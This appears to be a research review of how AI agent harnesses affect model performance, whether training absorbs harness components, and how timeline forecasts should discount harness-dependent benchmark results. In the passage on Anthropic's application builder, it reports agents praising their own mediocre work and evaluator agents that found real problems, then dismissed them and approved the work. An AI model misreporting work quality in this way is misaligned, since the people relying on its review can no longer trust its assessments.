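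Training also reduced the number of tokens the agent used per task, because the harness no longer had to send long instructions and tool descriptions with each request. Total tokens per task fell by 57% for spreadsheets (from about 533,000 to 232,000), 27% for AppWorld (from about 345,000 to 253,000) and 86% for chemistry (from about 128,000 to 18,000). Collecting the training data was slower than ordinary use because the reviewer had to read every step. In a timing test on chemistry, an attempt with a reviewer took 2.4 times as long as one without.

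### Whether the harness's guidance caused the gain

GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the student, so the student might simply have learned from a better model. To check this, Ye and colleagues trained copies of the student on other data and tested them in the minimal harness.

| Training data | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 |
| The student's own successful attempts | 31.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
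| GPT-5.6 Sol's own attempts | 20.0 | 32.1 | 12.0 |
| Attempts reviewed without the harness's guidance | 28.0 | 48.2 | 11.0 |
| Attempts reviewed with the harness's guidance | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 |

None of the alternatives helped much on spreadsheets and chemistry, so the guidance seems to have been essential there. On AppWorld, training on the student's own successes produced 23 of the 32 points gained, so ordinary practice would probably have produced most of the improvement even without the harness.

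The reviewer must also be capable enough to produce useful training data. In a test without training, Ye and colleagues used the same model as both worker and reviewer on the chemistry tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67%, about the same as the 66% it scored when the evolved harness ran as ordinary code. The much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36% as its own reviewer, compared with 48% when the harness ran as code. It replaced two-thirds of the steps, often for the worse, and without guidance its reviews lowered its score from 16% to 12%. A weak model can still absorb a harness with a strong reviewer, as the 9-billion-parameter student did.

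### Gains that training kept and gains it lost

*Harness-Zero*'s main comparison has no score for the trained model with the evolved harness reattached, so it doesn't show how much the harness would still help after training. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models before and after training, both with and without the evolved harness. Kimi K3 again improved the harness, but the small models were trained on their own best attempts inside it, without corrections from a stronger model. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and come from tasks used in neither harness design nor training.

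| Task and model | M, H₀ | M, H* | M*, H₀ | M*, H* | Share recovered | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 | 95% | 0.089 |
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 | 110% | −0.005 |
| Web navigation, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.256 | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.331 | None | 0.100 |

In travel planning, the larger model no longer benefited from the improved harness after training. The smaller one still did, although it had recovered nearly all of the original gain by itself. As a control, Tian and colleagues trained a copy of the larger model on the same attempts with the responses shuffled among them. Its score fell far below the untrained model's, so the content of the attempts mattered.

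The harness and the training brought the larger model to the same score partly by fixing different problems. The harness mainly stopped the model from repeating itself, whereas training mainly reduced the share of attempts that produced poor plans, from 28% to 5%. The smaller model is a better example of a function moving into the weights, because both the harness and the training made it more likely to deliver a plan at all. Training raised its delivery rate from 55% to 78% without the improved harness, while the untrained model reached 90% with it.

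Web navigation gave the opposite result. Most of the harness's improvement came from one change, keeping the last two web pages in the model's context instead of one. Training on attempts made with two pages did not help a model that was given only one. Tian and colleagues infer that training can absorb changes to a model's actions but not to the information it receives. This rule is based on two benchmarks and small models, so it may have exceptions, but the web result agrees with the earlier argument about fresh information.

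The form of the training data also determines whether a model absorbs a component or becomes dependent on it. *SkillCore* (2026) compares training on transcripts of attempts that relied on written skills with training on the same transcripts after the skills were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B tried to call a skill in 16.7% of tests. The rate fell to 2.6% after training on the transcripts without skills and rose to 44.5% after training on those that kept them. A 72-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, at 0.9% and 59.5%.

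Ye and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained their student on chemistry attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol had made inside the evolved harness. The student kept calling tools that the minimal harness did not have, and its score fell from 12% to 3%. A developer who trains on ordinary usage records could therefore make a harness harder to remove.

### Reinforcement learning inside a harness

The experiments described so far trained models to imitate selected steps. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to imitate, but it can use temporary help. *SkillScaffold* (2026) gave the model written skills during training, mostly on tasks it could not yet solve. Researchers later retested tasks that had benefited from the skills, this time without them, and found that success rates on four benchmarks had risen by 16.6 to 65.0 percentage points. The model had trained on these tasks, so ordinary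 practice may explain part of the rise.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a system in which a model absorbs some parts of its harness and continues to use the rest. As a 9-billion-parameter coding model trains, one helper model writes skills for tasks the coding model handles badly, and another revises its tools and the small programs that run automatically around them. On three sets of software bugs, the resulting agent beat standard reinforcement learning by 6.4 to 12.6 points. The model kept the benefit of the skills after the researchers removed them, while the tools and automatic programs remained part of the finished agent.

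Companies also train models for use in their own harnesses, but they publish less about the effects. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says that codex-1, a version of the reasoning model o3, was trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks "in a variety of environments". The model learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed, a loop that an older harness might have imposed. OpenAI also reported strong results without custom scaffolding. McAteer cites the announcement as evidence that reinforcement learning was now taking place inside the harness. That is plausible, but the announcement does not identify the harness used in training or give the model's scores before and after that training.

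The link between training and harness is clearer for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to work with compaction. OpenAI observed the model working for more than 24 hours on some tasks. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for the previous model. But OpenAI ran the new model with compaction on and at a higher reasoning setting, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the compaction training. OpenAI recommended the model only for coding "in Codex or Codex-like environments", which suggests that it had partly adapted to one kind of harness.

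Poolside's developers of the Laguna models take a similar approach and try to limit this effect.

According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning runs in the same harness that customers use, so a change to the product also changes the training. Before that, the developers fine-tune the model on 1.3 billion tokens of attempts from several other harnesses. They report that this variety helped the model generalise in internal tests.

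*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study, gives less reason for optimism about such variety. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four harnesses. This type of reinforcement learning favours attempts that beat the average for the same task. One version of the training calculated that average separately for each harness, and the other calculated it across all four.

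| Comparison on SWE-bench Verified | Separate averages | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the four training harnesses | 0.48 points | 0.77 points |
| Gain in an unseen minimal harness | −0.03 points | 0.13 points |

None of these gains is clearly different from zero. The choice of harness mattered much more, with a gap of 7.13 points between the best and worst of the four. The choice also had far more influence than the training on how often the model searched, edited or ran tests.

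However, this model solved only about 6% of the tasks, and it learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of making new attempts as it improved. Le and colleagues also had no comparison model trained in a single harness. Their results show that training in several harnesses does not guarantee a portable skill, but are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind commercial models.

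### A general skill or one harness's habits

A model that has absorbed a general skill should keep it in a harness it has never used. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested this with open coding models that developers had fine-tuned on successful work in particular harnesses. In their best-known result, a model from Nebius solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, its training harness, but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han cite this 29-point loss.

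The drop in score alone exaggerates how much of the training failed to transfer, because the base model also did worse in mini-SWE-agent. Comparing each trained model with its base model in the same harness gives a better estimate. The table gives this comparison for the Nebius model and SWE-Lego, which also learned from work in OpenHands.

| Harness | Nebius: before, after | Gain | SWE-Lego: before, after | Gain |
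|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (training harness) | 25.2, 49.7 | 24.5 | 29.0, 52.6 | 23.6 |
| Claude Code | 26.8, 46.0 | 19.2 | 23.2, 44.2 | 21.0 |
| OpenCode | 27.6, 35.8 | 8.2 | 18.4, 8.4 | −10.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0, 20.4 | 6.4 | 8.0, 37.6 | 29.6 |

The Nebius model kept most of its gain in Claude Code but only about a quarter of it in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego gained even more in mini-SWE-agent than in its training harness, but it scored 44 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands. It wrote tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read, so most attempts contained no usable action. A small translation program might restore much of the lost score, so a large loss can occur even when the model still has the underlying skill.

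The trained models' OpenHands scores come from published reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured the scores on the other harnesses themselves, so differences in settings may account for some of the gaps. The researchers attribute much of the loss to planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing, but the table cannot separate the effects of these habits from those of differences in tools and formats.

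The researchers tested the planning explanation by training a model. Running in Claude Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of the bugs without a plan and 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan for it. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 576 successful attempts by GLM-4.7, which had planned each repair before making it. The trained model solved 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% when it wrote its own, so with its own plans it recovered 87% of the gain from Sonnet's plans.

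This looks like absorption of a planner, but the experiment had no control trained on successful attempts without plans. The planning stage also let GLM-4.7 explore the code at length, so the student may have learned how to explore as well as how to plan.

Without a written plan, training added 10.0 points in Claude Code, but only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. If scores vary on a rerun as much as Liu and Han found, two runs on 500 tasks typically differ by about 1.6 points, so the OpenCode gain could easily be chance. The model kept its performance in a newer release of Claude Code with changed tools, where it solved 54.6% of tasks without a plan. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to the way Claude Code works, though not to a single version.

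Recent commercial models seem to transfer better between harnesses. Most of the seven that Liu and Han tested scored about as well in one harness as in another, and DeepSeek's final V4 models made better use of a working environment than the preview versions. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that training still leaves model families with different tool preferences, and recommends that harnesses adapt to them.

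Training on attempts in many formats does not always make a model perform well across harnesses. Nex-N1, an open model trained this way, scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues therefore recommend reporting at least one score from a harness outside the model's training. To support a claim of absorption, researchers should also report the base model's score in that harness, since some harnesses are harder for every model.

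## What developers removed, kept and added in systems in use

Training experiments can establish that a model is able to absorb a component, but not whether developers then remove it from their products. Evidence from products is less controlled because companies often change the model and the harness together and seldom publish the separate effect of each change. One of the fullest accounts comes from Anthropic, where an engineer built a harness for writing complete applications and then tried to simplify it as new models came out.

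### Anthropic's application builder

An earlier version of the harness needed the context resets described above, because compaction alone did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing its work too early. The engineer dropped the resets with Claude Opus 4.5, which no longer needed them. Long builds still needed room in the context window, and Anthropic's general kit for building agents now made it by compacting the history automatically.

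The new harness divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It left out most technical detail because an early mistake there could spread through the whole build. A generator then wrote the application in sprints, one feature at a time. After each sprint, an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it. If any grade fell below a threshold, the generator had to try again.

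The engineer used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. Early evaluators were also too lenient. They found real problems, then dismissed them and approved the work. The engineer had to rewrite their instructions several times before finding their grades reasonable.

To test the design, the engineer asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with the full harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (Bob, 2026). The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the player. The program built with the harness produced a playable game with some faults, including a wall that the engineer could not get past.

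The engineer first made a radical cut to this harness and tried some new ideas at the same time. That attempt failed, and the engineer couldn't tell which of the removed parts had mattered. The engineer then switched to removing components one at a time, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during that work.

| Component | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Dropped with Opus 4.5 | The model rarely finished too early |
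| Sprints | Dropped with Opus 4.6 | The model stayed on course without them |
| Planner | Kept | Without it, the application had fewer features |
| Evaluator | Moved from every sprint to the end of the build | It helped only where the work was hard for the model |
| Instructions for building AI features into the application | Added | Claude's training data covered the subject thinly |

The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked without sprints for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a recording button that captured no sound and audio clips that users could not move. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, which was true of much of the build with Opus 4.5 but less of it with Opus 4.6. This matches the earlier calculation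 about a checker.

These few runs are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can build a large application without sprints, since one success is enough to show that, but they are weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 needed sprints. Anthropic describes no build in which Opus 4.5 had the planner and evaluator but no sprints, and the game and music programs are too different for a useful comparison of their costs. The engineer also judged the results personally, and a second run of the single agent might have produced a working game.

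Removing one component at a time can hide overlap between components. The planner and the sprints both gave the generator some structure, so dropping the sprints may have been harmless partly because the planner remained. An engineer who tested each part separately could find that neither was essential, then discover that the model needed at least one of them. This may be partly why the first, radical cut failed.

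### The shortened instructions in Claude Code

McAteer supports the case for absorption with a report that Anthropic had deleted 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a harness gives the model before the user's request. Anthropic confirms the figure in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), but it made the cut only for its more advanced models, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. It reports "no measurable loss" in coding tests afterwards. Simon Willison repeats the figure, but his notes are from a talk with the Claude Code team, so they are not independent confirmation.

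Some of the deleted text described work that the model could now do by itself, but Anthropic moved other parts elsewhere in the harness.

| Old instructions | What replaced them | Absorbed by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules about comments in code | A request to match the surrounding code | Mostly |
| Examples of how to use tools | Tools with clearer options | Partly |
| Guidance on code review and verification | Skills that the model loads when needed | No, moved within the harness |
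| Tool instructions stated twice | A single statement in the tool's description | Only the need for repetition |

Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 80% falls into each group, so the figure is an upper limit on how much of the prompt Claude absorbed. The change to the comment rules is the clearest case of absorption. Older models often wrote poor comments, so Anthropic had told them to write none by default and to keep any comment to one short line. This was sometimes bad advice, for example when complicated code needed a longer explanation. Newer models can work out from the surrounding code what comments it needs.

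Some of the old instructions had also begun to hinder Claude. Anthropic found requests that contained both an instruction to document work as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. Anthropic also found that examples of tool use limited the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. These findings count against one reason Sutton's argument seemed weaker for wrappers, which was that a wrapper can become useless without getting in the way.

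A finding of "no measurable loss" does not rule out a small loss. Anthropic does not say how many tasks its evaluations contained, and by Liu and Han's calculation, even 445 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. The cut was also much larger than an earlier one. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that the system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Claude Code 2.0 was released with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its tool descriptions lost 88 lines but gained 70, a net loss of 18, so counting only the deletions would greatly exaggerate how much the harness shrank.

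While Anthropic was making the larger cut to the prompt, it also added automatic memory, more skills and a search function that finds tool descriptions when the model needs them. In Liu and Han's tests, later releases of Claude Code still sent more text with every step than either of the other two harnesses.

### Thirty-five releases on one model

Developers of coding harnesses add code quickly. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five open-source harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* and found that four averaged between 10 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code over the same period.

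One test of what this work achieved ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Each release attempted 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 attempts. The releases repaired between 23% and 39% of the bugs, with an average of 30.5% and no significant trend. One of the earliest releases had the best score.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues found, however, that average token use rose from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, an increase of 71%. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of a task grew by only about 8%, but later releases also took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole history at every turn, so extra turns quickly increase token use. In one release, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results. Token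 use rose 52% from the previous release, while the share of repaired bugs stayed at 26%. The automatic tests all passed because they checked whether the software ran correctly, not how well the agent worked.

The study could have missed a modest improvement. A task's result changed between two runs of the same release 12.3% of the time, so chance alone would typically make the averages of two releases differ by about 3.5 points. With that much noise, a study of 35 releases would reliably detect a steady rise only if it totalled at least four or five points. Each attempt also had a ten-minute limit, which may have penalised the later releases for taking more turns.

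The flat score shows that a harness's growth is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it. It does not show that the model had absorbed the harness, because the model never changed. Much of the new code was written for purposes other than repairing bugs. One of the largest changes, for example, translated the interface into other languages. Developers may also have been preparing for newer models than the one tested.

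Changes to a harness can still make a large difference if they address something the model lacks. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a coding model to a window of 20,480 tokens, which is very small for this kind of work. An addition to the harness shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With this addition, the model fully repaired 72 of 169 bugs, up from 43. The same addition helped three other models without further adjustment. A model with a much larger window would need this help less on the same bugs, though it could need it again on a longer project.

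### How much harnesses explain on a leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues found that differences between harnesses explained more of the variation in performance on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard than differences between models did, which seems to contradict the Qwen Code result. The leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks, in most cases with more than one harness.

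A statistical model that predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of a run explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the language model. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices for a given level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so such a change would equal about two years of falling prices.

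However, several features of the data favour the harness. Most harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so the calculation could fit each harness's effect to that benchmark, but it had to give each language model the same effect on every kind of task. All 18 models came from leading developers, which limits how much they could differ. The usual baseline was one general-purpose harness, in which the model writes Python code for every action. Gundlach and colleagues note that a different baseline would have changed many of their results.

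Other comparisons have the same difficulty. McAteer cites a test in which one model scored between 52.4 and 76.2 in different harnesses, and concludes that "half the agent is the harness". But Liu and Han describe a test in which a single harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so part of a large gap can come from how carefully someone connected the harness. Liu and Han also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

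Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to remain important or become more so, but they call this a personal view and say they have too little data over time to measure a trend. Harnesses could have a large effect at one date even if models absorb them quickly, because developers could replace each harness as soon as a new model made it unnecessary. The large effect does mean that anyone comparing two models from different years should check which harness each used.

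### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games provide a better test, because people have run successive models with and without the same kind of help. In the OpenAI comparison described earlier, retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also used about one-sixth as many output tokens, since it no longer had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

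OpenAI trains its models to work with these two features and uses them in its own products. The official harness therefore removed something the model normally relies on, as well as omitting extra help, so the gain differs from one produced by a harness that contains a strategy for a particular game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, drew a similar distinction in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the results state the settings and the cost.

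ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on its semi-private games, which it does not publish. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own service to preserve reasoning and compact the history. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
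|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The adapter added 61.5 points even with the reasoning setting at "none", where there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of its benefit probably came from keeping a fuller history. From low effort upwards, the adapter's advantage shrank as the model thought more before each move, which suggests that extra thinking can partly make up for lost memory. But at high effort, the standard run cost $40,705, more than twice the $18,817 cost of the adapter run.

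By the test set out earlier, these components have moved to the provider, because switching them off sharply lowers the score. The weights contain part of the skill of using them, but not the storage itself. There is no sign that the gain shrinks with a better model. It was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 35.9 for GPT-6 Astra, although the two models played different sets of games.

A forecaster who tracked the score instead of the component would have measured an absorption lag of about five weeks for Sol's level of performance. OpenAI published Sol's 38.3% at the end of July 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% without the provider's memory features early in September. The difference in games probably does not explain Astra's higher score. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, scores on the public and semi-private sets should agree within 15 points, and Astra was 24 points ahead.

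ARC Prize's examination of the games suggests that Astra managed partly through its notes, which were unusually precise and compact, with its own shorthand for object positions, rules and next moves. A model that writes better notes needs less help from a system that remembers everything. But Astra may also have understood the games better in the first place, and the scores cannot separate these two explanations.

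The lag is unknown near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97% to 100% for the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in November 2026, but does not say which harness produced each one. Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort the apparent rate of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain.

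### Whether the harness moves or shrinks

The Anthropic engineer concluded that "the space of interesting harness combinations doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves to new places. Developers do keep building. Anthropic removed sprints and wrote new instructions for AI features in the same project, and it shortened Claude Code's prompt while adding memory and skills. It is harder to establish whether the new parts improve results as much as the old ones once did, and the Qwen Code releases are a reason not to assume so.

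The clearest shift is from instructions about how to work toward tools that the model operates itself. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives an example from BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. A conventional harness puts the whole result of every search into the model's context. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model took over choosing what to read, but this required a new component, a place to run its code.

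Compaction on the same test also became more useful with newer models. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction Anthropic allowed it, whereas Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember, though the newer models were presumably also better at searching. In its example from the game Pokémon, after 14,000 steps Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, two of them nearly identical notes about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including lessons from its own mistakes, and had won three gym badges.

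Models can also write components that people used to write. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a closed environment for running code, and the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. These programs did some of the same kind of work as the hand-built game harnesses that ARC Prize had excluded from its ranking. The code still runs outside the model's weights, but people didn't design it, which matters most for judging whether the model needs their help.

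Developers added other components because models act more freely. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent run commands without asking the user each time, so Anthropic has a second Claude check whether each command is safe. Sandboxes and permissions serve a similar purpose, and a better model does not make them unnecessary. McAteer expects models to absorb most of the rest of the harness but expects this part to grow, along with rules for when an agent may interrupt a person.

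Cost limits the use of harness components in practice. Bob, who runs more than 30 coding sessions a day at $1 to $5 each, objects that few users would pay 22 times as much for a better result on one showcase project. For ordinary work, a component has to improve the average session by more than it costs. A cheaper or more reliable model can make a component not worth its cost, even if it still helps a little.

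On a fixed task, the evidence suggests that a harness contributes less as models improve. Opus 4.6 needed less checking than Opus 4.5 on similar parts of a build, and Astra, without the same assistance, scored higher than Sol did with it. For products as a whole, Anthropic's "moves" fairly describes what developers do, but "doesn't shrink" is still a guess about how much their work contributes. Testing it would require repeated runs of each new model with a minimal harness and with the best available one, on tasks about equally hard for that model. If the gain from the better harness stayed the same over several generations of models, Anthropic's claim would be right. If it fell even on the hardest work, developers would be adding parts that their models no longer needed.

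## How much to discount a harness-dependent milestone in a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast can cover what people will do with a model and the best software they can put around it, or what the model will do on its own, including on tasks for which nobody has built a harness. A harness-dependent milestone needs little discount in a forecast about the whole system, but in a forecast about the model alone, the size of the discount can determine the predicted date.

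### Forecasts about systems and forecasts about models

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suit different forecasts. Astra reached 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, and this is the relevant score for a company buying a system for unfamiliar puzzle games, since customers can use those features too. OpenAI's announcement highlighted this score, according to EconoTimes (2026). The 62.7% score is more useful to a researcher because it shows what the model can do with only its own notes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only with the provider's features.

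Purpose-built systems also count in a forecast about systems. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and that the winning programs run offline. This score is higher than Astra's in the standard harness, although the two systems probably played different sets of games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as efficient methods designed specifically for the contest. Tufa Labs' result is good evidence that people can automate such games, but weak evidence about general-purpose models.

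But somebody has to build each task-specific harness, so a forecaster who expects AI to take over thousands of kinds of work can't assume that thousands of good harnesses will exist. Such a broad forecast depends partly on native capability, even if it is nominally about systems.

Gundlach and colleagues give similar advice to leaderboard designers. They would predict ordinary use by testing every model in the harness that customers will have, and find the most a system can do by taking its best score across several harnesses.

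### Arguments over the size of the discount

The main argument for a large discount is that the harness may contain the hard part of the task. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that the ARC Prize Foundation released to make this point. It scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying moves that people had made, so the score would be the same with any model. Most harnesses contain much less of the solution, but outsiders may find it hard to tell how much.

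In a 2024 debate on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI forecasters, one participant compared heavily scaffolded models with the Egyptian army in the 1973 war against Israel. Its units had rehearsed a script so thoroughly that they fought as if they had better officers, but they lost cohesion when the script ended. A harness can likewise divide up a job so that the model does only the parts it is good at. Another participant replied that this objection applied mainly to narrow tasks and specialised harnesses, and that general-purpose components could help a model with a very wide range of work, as a text editor helps people. The essayist whose post they were discussing agreed that success with a specialised harness would be poor evidence of general reasoning, but had also grown more sceptical of general-purpose harnesses because giving models goals and long-term memory had helped less than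 expected.

The main argument for a small discount is that a large one can be right for today's model but badly wrong for one released a year later. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On that trend, a harness that let a model handle tasks twice as long would put it only four months ahead, which would hardly matter in a forecast for five years' time.

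This argument assumes that better models will eventually do what the harness did. They won't if the harness supplies fresh information, and they may take a long time if it supplies expert judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, also covers tests of tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. A harness that contained an expert's sense of what makes a good evaluation could therefore keep its lead for much longer than four months.

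Instead of discounting the milestone, a forecaster can also treat it as early notice and expect a model alone to achieve the same result after the usual absorption lag. Greenblatt (2024) makes a related argument about cost in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. If a method can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably cost far less within a few years, so tests that allow a lot of computation give earlier warning.

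A harness-dependent milestone gives the most reliable early notice when the forecast concerns the same task, because a later model may reach the same score without having the broader ability that the benchmark was supposed to measure. When OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in its series, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimated that o3 might score under 30% on the next one, even with a lot of computation.

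### How forecasters have treated harness gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured the value of harnesses and similar improvements in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p*, with the improvement. Davidson and colleagues estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need for the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

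gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement is worth as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute.

This measure can also roughly predict the absorption lag. If training compute grows by a factor of G each year, larger models match a gain of g after log g / log G years. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Improvement | Tested on | Gain | Running cost | Years to catch up |
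|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10× | More than 1.6 |
| LATS, an agent harness | Short coding problems | More than 10 | About 80× | More than 1.7 |
| Training a model to use tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20 | 1× | More than 2.2 |
| A verifier that picks from 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 | 200× | More than 2.4 |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single one. Most are lower limits, because the published results often showed only that the improved model beat some larger one. They also warn that a gain on one benchmark is usually worth less overall than the increase in compute that would produce the same gain, because more compute tends to help with everything. They could not say how the gains change as models grow. Step-by-step prompting typically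 helped larger models more, so a component's value may rise before it falls.

Their safety advice depends on how harmful a mistake would be. They suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, because someone may later improve it cheaply. A developer deciding on safeguards therefore has reason to discount a dangerous harness-dependent result less than someone who only wants the most accurate date.

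In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts sudden increases in usefulness from "unhobbling", his term for changes that remove obvious limits on a model, such as giving it tools, a longer context window or a harness. But the series' central graph shows only the growth in base models. A forecaster who adds gains from unhobbling to that growth has to avoid counting a component twice, once when it improves a harness and again when a later model absorbs it.

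METR measures a model together with a general-purpose harness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long human experts take. For each new model, METR tries several harnesses on a small set of development tasks, chooses one, and then runs the main test on other tasks. The candidates include a plain loop called ReAct, the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex, and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals before the harness carries out the highest-rated one.

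In a February comparison, METR (2026) found no significant difference between models' performance in its own harnesses and in commercial ones, although sceptics had suspected that METR's harnesses made models look weaker than they were. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's ReAct harness in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's Triframe harness in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR's time horizons for these models would therefore have been about the same with a more elaborate general-purpose harness, so forecasters who use them have little reason to discount them further for the harness.

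Preliminary results also suggested that GPT-5 worked better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 with the plain loop. Opus 4.5 was the newer model, so this could be a sign of absorption, but the two models also came from different companies.

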